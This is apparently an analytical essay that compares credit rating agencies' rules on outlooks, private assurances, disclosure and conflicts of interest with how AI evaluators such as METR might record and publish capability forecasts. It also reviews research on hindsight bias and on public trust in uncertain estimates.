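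A rating outlook is a published opinion on which way a rating is likely to move. It can be positive, negative, stable or, rarely, "developing", which means the rating could go either way. Moody's outlooks look about 18 months ahead. A watchlist entry is a stronger signal. It means Moody's has opened a formal review, which it aims to finish in about 90 days by changing or confirming the rating. According to *The Information Value of Credit Rating Outlooks* (Hamilton, 2006), Moody's gives a firm a negative outlook if its finances worsen but might recover, and starts a review once it believes the damage is lasting.

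Moody's also publishes an outlook when it expects no change. In Hamilton's data, an average of 59% of issuers had a stable outlook, 20% had a negative outlook, 10% had a positive outlook, and 11% were under review. Investors therefore don't have to guess what the lack of a signal means. An evaluator could get the same benefit by forecasting every model's results on a fixed schedule, including those it expects to match the trend.

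Before 2002, a Moody's analyst could set a rating outlook after consulting a manager. From 2003, a full rating committee had to meet first, as it always had for watchlist decisions. Outlooks were therefore closer to an employee's forecast at first, and later became the agency's official forecasts.

### Public signals and private assurances

The main international rules are in the *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2015) from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of securities regulators. Under the code, agencies and their employees should not give borrowers, the banks arranging a deal or the people who use the ratings "any assurance or guarantee" about the outcome of a rating decision, openly or by implication. Agencies have some flexibility in how they follow the code, but an agency that departs from it should explain why.

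The 2008 version of IOSCO's code banned assurances of a particular rating "prior to a rating assessment". IOSCO dropped that phrase in 2015, so an agency can't defend an assurance by saying it had already begun its analysis. Some agencies' own codes have kept the older form. CI Ratings, for example, forbids assurances of a particular rating before a thorough analysis.

The danger is clearest with the complex securities that banks built from pools of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators worried that agencies were advising banks on how to design products the agencies would later rate. If an agency says in advance which grade a design will get, the bank can adjust the design until it just qualifies. The agency then has to choose between keeping its word and judging the finished product with an open mind. Under IOSCO's current code, agencies should not make recommendations to a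 borrower that could affect its rating, or use promises or threats about ratings to win business.

The code allows preliminary indications, in which an agency tells a possible client roughly what grade to expect before the client hires it. IOSCO treats this as a conflict of interest that the agency must manage and disclose, partly because it lets clients shop around. Suppose each of three agencies independently has a one-in-three chance of being too generous about a bond. A client who asks all three and hires the most generous has a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of getting an inflated grade, compared with 33% for a client who asks only one. To expose this shopping around, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) makes agencies disclose everything that issuers submit for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer then goes elsewhere.

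It isn't always clear whether a signal is public or private. Atwood (2017) describes an IOSCO report on other products that agencies sell, including private, confidential, expected, indicative and provisional ratings. IOSCO wrote the report after receiving many questions about what these products were.

An outlook and a private assurance can contain the same prediction. But a committee produces an outlook under set procedures and releases it to everyone at once, while only one client hears an assurance, often when the agency is hoping for that client's business. Evaluators face a similar situation when they negotiate with developers over access. An employee who says during those talks that a model will probably fall below a danger threshold is giving a private assurance, even if publishing the same forecast would have been fine. A developer could collect such hints from several evaluators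 and give access to the most reassuring evaluator.

### Notice, timing and trading

In 2013, the European Union amended its regulation to extend most of the rules on ratings to outlooks, reasoning that outlooks affect investors and markets about as much as ratings do. An agency that publishes an outlook must state the period in which it expects the rating to change. It must also name the lead analyst and the person who approved the outlook, even though IOSCO's code makes the agency as a whole responsible for a rating.

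Under the European rule, the agency must tell the borrower about a rating or outlook, and the main reasons for it, at least one full working day before publication so that the borrower can point out factual errors. The agency must also say publicly whether it changed anything as a result. Anthropic had a broader opportunity to review and edit METR's observations of Claude Mythos 5.2, though METR had seen much more confidential material than most rating reports would contain. Still, the European rule shows how an organization can let the subject of a report check the facts without letting it negotiate the conclusion.

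Agencies that rate government debt must publish a calendar each December with the dates of the next year's ratings and outlooks. The dates must be Fridays, and publication must come after markets close. An agency that departs from the calendar must explain why in detail. A calendar makes it harder to time an announcement to suit anyone, and would also help an evaluator that has made a forecast and not yet published the result.

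European law treats ratings and outlooks as inside information until they are published, and agencies must keep a list of everyone who sees them before then. Staff involved in ratings may not disclose anything about possible future ratings, except to the borrower or its representatives. An analyst who polled a dozen colleagues about next year's downgrades and posted the average on a web forum, as Jurkovic did with METR's time horizon, would almost certainly break this rule.

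The European Union bans analysts and people close to them from trading the shares or bonds of any company in the analyst's main area of work, though they can hold diversified funds. Someone who owns a company's securities, or recently worked for it, can't take part in rating it. If an analyst leaves to join a company they helped rate, the agency must review the analyst's relevant work from the previous two years.

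American rules are similar. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires agencies to have procedures to prevent staff from leaking a pending rating decision or trading on confidential information (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). It lets agencies take money from the issuers they rate if they disclose and manage the conflict. But it forbids an agency to issue a rating for a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year, or to rate a company whose securities the responsible analysts own directly.

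### What happens after a signal

Hamilton, who also co-wrote default studies for Moody's, followed 7,431 bond issuers that Moody's rated between January 1995 and September 2005. Moody's downgraded the issuer in 60.9% of its reviews for a possible downgrade and upgraded the issuer in 62.6% of its reviews for a possible upgrade. Outlooks were weak predictors over short periods but improved quickly beyond a year, as expected of a signal with an 18-month horizon.

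The success rate depends on how one counts. Within a year, Moody's downgraded 73% of the issuers on review for a downgrade, compared with 60.9% by another count. The difference is presumably in part because Moody's sometimes confirmed a rating and then cut it a few months later.

Outlooks also improved predictions of default. Hamilton measured this with the accuracy ratio, which is 1 if every issuer that defaults had a lower rating than every issuer that survives, and 0 if the ratings are no better than chance. Over five years, Moody's ratings alone scored 0.662. Moving each rating by one grade for a positive or negative outlook, and by two for a review, raised the score to 0.711. An accuracy ratio of *A* means that a randomly chosen defaulter had a lower rating than a randomly chosen survivor with probability (1 + *A*)/2, counting ties as half, so the adjustment raised this probability from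 about 83% to 86%. Hamilton chose the adjustment using the same data, so the gain might be smaller on other data, but notes that Altman and Rijken independently arrived at similar adjustments in 2005.

Researchers had known for years that one downgrade tends to be followed by another. In Hamilton's data, this pattern virtually disappeared when the analysis accounted for outlooks and reviews. Like the American crop forecasters, rating agencies make changes in small steps, but readers can tell from an outlook when to expect another one.

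Markets react much more to reviews than to outlooks. Hamilton converted the prices of credit default swaps, which insure investors against a default, into equivalent ratings for 1,578 firms. From 90 days before a review began to 90 days after, the implied rating moved by about one notch. Slightly less than half of this happened before the announcement, and the rest in the ten days after it. Negative outlooks moved the implied rating by only about a fifth of a notch, and positive ones hardly at all.

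Even when investors seem to react to a review, they may be reacting to other news, because Moody's sometimes starts a review on the same day that a company announces a merger or something else important. Studies of price levels have the same difficulty. Kioko and Johnson (2015), in *The Economic Value of Rating Outlooks in the Municipal Securities Market*, found that American municipal bonds with a negative outlook paid significantly higher interest. Investors may have demanded more because of the outlook, or because they had noticed the same problems as the agency. *The roles of rating outlooks* notes that there is less research on outlooks than on watchlists.

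A warning can also change what the borrower does. In 2006, Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits proposed that a watchlist entry works as an implicit contract, in which the firm tries to repair its finances and the agency waits to see whether it succeeds. In *The economic function of credit rating agencies*, Bannier and Hirsch tested this on Moody's ratings from 1982 to 2004. Watchlists seemed mainly to give investors better information about strong borrowers. For weak borrowers, the results were consistent with an implicit contract that discouraged them from taking more risk. The evidence is indirect because ratings data don't show what managers would have done without the warning.

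If Bannier and Hirsch are right, some downgrade reviews ended without a downgrade because the firm heeded the warning and cut its debts. A simple score would count these successful reviews as false alarms. It would also count an AI forecast as wrong if the predicted result didn't occur because developers had heeded the forecast.

### Foresight or commitment

Moody's decides both when to open a review and how to close it, so the 60.9% doesn't show how much it foresaw. An agency could issue warnings about randomly chosen firms, then downgrade them all to avoid looking wrong, and every warning would come true. Moody's clearly doesn't go that far, since many of its reviews don't end in the change it signalled, but a published warning could still make a downgrade more likely in a close case.

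Defaults are better evidence of foresight because an agency doesn't decide whether a firm pays its debts. The improvement in Hamilton's accuracy ratio therefore suggests that outlooks contain real information. This test is imperfect, though, because a warning can raise a weak firm's borrowing costs and help cause the default.

A more direct test would compare the default rates of firms that Moody's cut to the same grade with and without a warning. If Moody's downgraded some of the warned firms mainly to be consistent with its warning, those firms would be healthier than their new grade implied, and the warned group would default less often. The comparison would have to allow for other differences between the groups, since firms downgraded without a warning may have suffered a sudden shock.

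An evaluator could have staff forecast results for every model, then publish a random half of the forecasts and seal the rest, an experiment that would be hard for a rating agency to run. If results were closer to the published forecasts than to the sealed ones, publication was probably affecting the measurements or the developers.

This would take far too long for time horizons. Suppose forecasts typically miss by one doubling, and publishing a forecast pulls the result 10% of the way towards it, shrinking the typical miss to 0.9 doublings. The natural logarithms of the two misses differ by 0.105. With *n* independent forecasts in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1/√n. For the difference to be twice its standard error, *n* has to be (2/0.105)², or about 360. An evaluator that tests 20 models a year would need 36 years to fill both groups.

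A quicker test would be to have a second team that hasn't seen the forecast remeasure some of the same models. If expectations have no effect, the first team's result should be closer to the forecast than the second team's about half the time. If it is closer in, say, 25 cases out of 30, the forecast has probably influenced the first team. This would detect only large effects, but those matter most.

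### Where the comparison breaks down

A credit rating is a forecast that outsiders can check against defaults. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports that 130 firms with a rating at the start of 2024 defaulted during the year, 97 of which had started the year in the lowest category, CCC/C. If a wrong outlook leads an agency to a wrong rating, defaults may eventually expose the mistake. An AI evaluator presents its result as a measurement, and no later event shows whether a model's time horizon was really 12 hours, so an error caused by a wrong forecast may never be exposed.

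Readers also expect different things from rating agencies and AI evaluators. European agencies must state that a rating is their opinion and that people should rely on it only to a limited degree, so readers aren't surprised that an agency had an opinion before it issued the rating. People who read a measured time horizon assume that the staff's expectations did not affect it. Publishing an expectation is therefore riskier for an evaluator than for a rating agency.

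Most known AI forecasts, such as Jurkovic's poll and Cotra's March guess, are also much less formal than outlooks. METR's official projection for OpenAI's models is more like an outlook, but METR deliberately estimated high, whereas an outlook gives the direction the agency considers likely.

The biggest difference between credit ratings and AI evaluations may be how firms and developers can respond to a warning. A firm with a negative outlook can sell a division and pay off debt, which improves its rating and makes it safer. A developer that trains for the test raises the score without necessarily making the model generally more capable. Firms can also make their accounts look better than they are, and developers can respond to a warning by fixing a real safety problem. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the likely response would improve the model or only its result. For example,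 it can safely warn a developer that its safeguards look weak.

### Which rules evaluators could adopt

| Rule for rating agencies | For evaluators |
|---|---|
| Give no private assurances about a result | Adopt, including during talks about access |
| Publish signals to everyone at once | Adopt, except when a danger justifies telling a government first |
| State the period a signal covers | Adopt |
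| Have a committee approve every signal | Adopt for official forecasts only |
| Forbid staff to discuss possible future results | Adopt for staff with confidential information |
| Give the subject a day to correct facts | Adopt for results, but not for forecasts made without the developer's information |
| Ban staff from trading in what they rate | Adopt, and extend it to bets on results |
| Refuse clients who supply 10% or more of revenue | Hard to adopt |
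| Publish the record of past performance | Adopt, including forecasts that were wrong |

A committee makes sense when the organization wants to issue a forecast in its own name, but it would be a poor way to collect personal forecasts because it would replace staff members' differing estimates with one agreed figure. Rating agencies have good reason to silence their analysts, since a hint about a downgrade can move a bond's price within minutes. If an evaluator applied the same ban to every employee, it would end personal forecasts like Cotra's, including those that rely only on public information.

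The 10% limit would rule out most paid evaluation of leading AI models. An evaluator with four developers as equal clients would get 25% of its revenue from each, and there may not be enough leading developers for any evaluator to stay under the limit. Disclosing large clients is more practical. The European Union requires credit-rating agencies to name every client that provides more than 5% of their revenue. It also forbids fees that depend on the rating, and Apollo Research's rules similarly forbid fees that depend on an evaluation's result.

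European agencies must also give notice when they plan to change their methods. They publish the proposal with their reasons, take comments for a month, and later say which ratings the change is likely to affect. An evaluator could do the same before introducing a new task suite, without revealing the tasks. Anyone with a forecast pending when METR moved to suite 1.1 would have wanted such notice.

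Small evaluators may find these rules excessive. The European Union lets rating agencies with fewer than 50 employees apply for exemption from several organizational rules, such as having independent board members, a separate compliance department and a rotation of analysts. They have to show that the rules would be disproportionate and that they have other ways to protect their analysts' independence. The exemption doesn't cover the bans on trading and leaks, which cost little to follow even for an organization the size of METR.

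## Whether published forecasts make an evaluator more credible

People can trust an evaluator too much as well as too little. Readers who learn that staff expected a high score have some reason to doubt a high score, so a published forecast could lower their trust while leaving them better informed. It is therefore worth asking whether forecasts help people trust an evaluator the right amount, as well as whether they increase trust.

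### Results that look obvious afterwards

A recorded forecast makes it harder for people to claim, once a result is out, that they knew it all along. People said this about METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic within days. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that 1.3 times or 3 times would not have been surprising.

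Four days later, the commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that this had been "obviously happening". Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz was more surprised that others were surprised, including METR, whose team reportedly "did not expect substantial acceleration". The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

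METR's team has no known dated forecast, so it is hard to say how wrong the team was. "Did not expect substantial acceleration" could mean an expected speedup of 1.1 times or 1.4 times. If the team had sealed a numerical forecast before starting work at Anthropic on August 12, everyone could now see how far it was from the result.

Stefano DellaVigna, who helped found the Social Science Prediction Platform, has the same complaint about readers of economics. He says in Times Higher Education's *Prediction markets offered as boost to science integrity* that people go "in a split second" from finding a result interesting to "I knew it already". Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of "Obviousness" with Prediction Platforms* connects this to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who wrote about it some 70 years earlier. Lazarsfeld listed several findings about American soldiers in the Second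 World War, gave a plausible reason for each, and then revealed that the real findings were the opposite.

Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and some have measured it by recording people's predictions first. In a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, students estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues put the average hindsight effect across 95 studies at 0.39 standard deviations. An evaluator's staff are presumably prone to the same bias, so some will sincerely misremember what they expected of the last model.

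Writing a prediction down may not change how obvious the result feels, though. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether pre-registration protects researchers from hindsight bias and found no link (*Preregistration and hindsight bias*). According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how much they had expected their results. The correlation with pre-registration was −0.01, and with a sample of that size a true correlation stronger than about 0.12 is unlikely.

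That result counts against the idea that publishing a forecast will keep an evaluator's staff humble. But the presenters had chosen whether to pre-register, and a pre-registered plan need not contain a probability. A published forecast also has a simpler use, since anyone told that "everybody knew" what the result would be can check what the staff predicted.

Recorded forecasts also show which results deserve a second look. The economist Eva Vivalt argues in *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*, an article in The Conversation, that expert predictions can strengthen research. A result far from what informed people expected may be a discovery or a sign that the test is broken. But readers can also learn how surprising a result was from a sealed forecast that the evaluator reveals later, so this is a better argument for recording forecasts than for publishing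 them early.

### Suspicion that the evaluator found what it expected

If an evaluator publicly forecasts a high score and then measures one, a critic can say that the expectation biased the result. The evaluator's defenders can reply that the staff would have had the same expectation without publishing it, and that readers who know about it can take it into account. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much knowing the expectation helps readers.

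Suppose a model's capability is either high or low, with even odds, and a test gets it right 90% of the time. The staff expect "high". There is a 20% chance that they report "high" whatever the test shows, perhaps because they keep looking for faults in the test until they get that answer. Otherwise they report what the test shows.

Out of 100 such models, 50 are high and 50 are low. The evaluator reports "high" for 46 of the high ones, 10 regardless of the test and 36 because the test is right. It also reports "high" for 14 of the low ones, 10 regardless of the test and 4 because the test is wrong. So 46 of its 60 "high" reports (77%) are correct, as are 36 of its 40 "low" reports (90%). The bias doesn't make "low" reports less reliable, because this evaluator reports "low" only when the test result is low.

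Readers may instead know that the evaluator leans one way but have no idea which. If it leaned towards "low", it would make 36 correct "high" reports and 4 incorrect ones per 100 models. Adding these to the 46 correct and 14 incorrect reports gives 82 correct out of 100, so a "high" report supports 82% confidence, and by symmetry so does a "low" report.

Finally, suppose publishing the forecast gives staff a reputation to defend and raises the bias to 0.4. By the same calculation, 47 of 70 "high" reports would be correct, or 67%.

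| What readers know | Bias | Confidence after "high" | Confidence after "low" | Expected Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The evaluator leans one way, but not which | 0.2 | 82% | 82% | 0.148 |
| It leans towards "high" | 0.2 | 77% | 90% | 0.143 |
| It leans towards "high", and publishing made this worse | 0.4 | 67% | 90% | 0.181 |

The last column shows how well readers would do if they used these confidence levels as their own forecasts. Knowing which way the evaluator leans improves their score only slightly. If publication raised the bias from 0.2 to just 0.22, it would cancel that improvement, and if it raised the bias to 0.4, readers would be much worse off than they were at 0.2 without knowing the direction.

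The knowledge can still matter a lot for a particular decision. An official who restricts a model only if at least 80% sure its capability is high would act on 82% but not on 77%. Readers who had assumed the evaluator was unbiased would have given either report a 90% chance of being right. They would learn to trust "high" reports less but could trust "low" ones as much as before.

Publication therefore lets readers know which result to discount, but it helps them only if it doesn't increase the bias much. In practice, readers won't know how big the bias is. The example also assumes that the staff forecast no better than a coin toss. If they do forecast better than that, a forecast of "high" is some evidence that the answer is high, and readers should discount a high result less.

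If the evaluator sealed its forecast and revealed it with the result, readers could make the same adjustment, and staff would have no public prediction to defend while they ran the test. After its coding-tool trial, METR could have revealed a sealed forecast to show that its staff had not expected the slowdown they measured.

### Mistaking a forecast for a measurement

Another objection is that people will confuse what an evaluator's staff expect with what the evaluator has found. METR's experience suggests that this worry is realistic. In its essay on communicating surprising results, METR recalls that many people took its time horizon paper to be about all tasks, although METR meant only software tasks that a program can score and the paper discussed this limit at length. If readers can miss that qualification, they can certainly miss a note that a claim is only a guess by some of the staff.

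METR kept writing short summaries because it reasoned that other people would write them anyway, with less knowledge and perhaps less care. It tries to make its description as accurate as it can at every length, from one sentence to a full report. An evaluator could likewise write the one-sentence version of its forecast itself.

Withholding forecasts also wouldn't keep opinion out of an evaluator's reports. In the Anthropic assessment, METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR clearly labelled this as an uncertain judgement, and readers who can interpret such a judgement can probably interpret a forecast.

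In an essay, METR says it kept the slowdown in its chart title partly because its staff's view of AI might be wrong. But it also warns that hurried readers would misunderstand the data if it presented nothing else. METR says it tries not to distort results to fit its worldview, and generally puts accuracy and rigour ahead of influence. It aims to convince itself and an informed, sceptical audience, and tries not to chase clicks at the expense of understanding.

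These are good principles, but outsiders can't tell from a finished report whether METR followed them. The staff's forecasts would make that easier to judge. If an evaluator kept emphasizing the results its staff had predicted and playing down the others in its headlines, outsiders could see the pattern after a dozen or so reports.

### What uncertainty and mistakes do to trust

No study appears to have tested how staff forecasts affect trust in an AI evaluator. The nearest evidence is about official statistics, witnesses and weather warnings.

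Evaluators may fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another with 1,531 people on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

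| Compared with the estimate alone | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Range | 0.17 standard deviations lower (not significant) | 0.02 higher (not significant) |
| Vague statement | 0.75 lower | 0.28 lower |

In the second experiment, the vague statement again reduced trust in the number, but not in the source. The researchers also tried ranges half as wide and twice as wide, with vague statements to match, and these changes had only small and inconsistent effects on trust. An evaluator therefore probably loses little trust by giving a wide range, and more by saying vaguely that the future is uncertain.

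Those numbers described the present or the past, and people might judge predictions differently. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed 2,309 people in Britain an estimate of either current or future deaths from COVID-19. Adding a range had a minimal effect on trust in both cases. In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a current hospitalization rate slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

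Kerr and colleagues cite a less reassuring experiment, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number expressed less trust in scientists generally. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, across several studies, 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when people react in opposite ways.

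None of these experiments tested what happens when a forecast turns out wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues came closer in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), in which people judged witnesses who had made a mistake. Witnesses lost more credibility if they had been confident about the mistaken part of their testimony than if they had been unsure. After a mistake, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a more confident one.

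In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes proved to be a false alarm. More false alarms led to lower trust and worse decisions, but slightly reducing them did not significantly change whether people followed the advice. When the advice included the probability of freezing, people followed it more and made better decisions.

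An evaluator may lose less trust over a missed forecast if it gave a probability than if it sounded sure. If staff give a result a 29% chance and it happens, they were somewhat unlucky or somewhat wrong, but readers can see that they allowed for it. Readers would have no such reason to excuse a forecast that ruled the result out.

A wrong forecast could also make readers trust the measurement more, because publishing a result that contradicts the staff's forecast shows that they didn't bend the result to match. But people who hear only "METR was wrong" may doubt the measurement as well, even though forecasting and measuring are different skills. The experiments with witnesses and weather warnings can't show how common that reaction would be.

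### Judgement behind redactions

METR's assessment of Anthropic required much more trust than a time horizon does. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The main public evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

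Outsiders can argue about those figures, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got "the verdict without the evidence". Brinsa also describes the main conclusion as the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that some were unconvinced. Publishing each person's estimate would have shown how divided the team was without revealing anything Anthropic wanted to protect.

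The details that readers couldn't see affected what they were told. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

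Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this information to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra argued that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement. Outsiders generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, she wrote, but as far as possible they shouldn't have to trust its answers to hard scientific questions. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which ones are competent, and developers can less easily get away with choosing friendly ones. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. In its own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR described its methods but left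 out its prompts and code.

Even someone who works at METR can be limited to the public version of an assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed the Anthropic assessment without having worked on it or seen the unredacted version. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

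### Whether a scored record would be a fair test

When evidence has to stay secret, a record of scored forecasts could give readers another way to judge the people who interpreted it. But much of what METR had to judge at Anthropic can't be scored. No later event will show whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because nobody can rerun the year without AI.

Staff can still make forecasts that follow from their conclusions. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate and keeps doing so, the next six months should bring roughly as much progress as a year used to. A correct forecast would support METR's estimate of the pace, though it would not show the cause. Staff could also forecast when Anthropic will announce that it has crossed its threshold, but the date would depend partly on company politics because Anthropic makes that decision.

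Predicting benchmark scores also differs from reading internal documents and interviewing a company's employees. A bad forecasting record should still worry readers, since someone who is often 95% sure and wrong about benchmarks is probably also overconfident in what they conclude from interviews. A good record is weaker evidence of sound judgment in interviews and document review, because a forecaster can do well on benchmarks by extending a trend.

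A better test would compare forecasts that staff made before and after they saw the confidential evidence. This would show readers how strongly the evidence had moved the team without revealing the evidence itself. Suppose a team gives a 20% chance that a developer's progress has doubled in speed before starting work there, and an 80% chance afterwards. The team's odds have gone from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1, a factor of 16. A sceptical reader who started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, could apply the same factor and reach 46%.

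The factor is only as good as the team's reasoning, and it also reflects whatever the team learned from public sources between the two forecasts. To check the reasoning, the team can make both forecasts about questions that will have public answers, such as how the developer's next model will score on an outside benchmark. If the forecasts made after access regularly score better than those made before, and better than those of outsiders who saw only the public news, the team is learning from evidence that readers can't see. This would take years, as any forecasting record does, and the later forecasts would have to stay sealed until the models were public.

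Showing the evidence to more people would test METR's judgement more directly. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator with the same access could also write down its conclusions before reading METR's. Developers shouldn't treat a good forecasting record as a reason to redact more, because even an excellent forecaster can misread a set of documents.

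An evaluator can start by publishing the forecast it makes before the developer gives it access, which takes very little effort. The team hasn't seen anything confidential at that point, so the developer has no good reason to redact the forecast.
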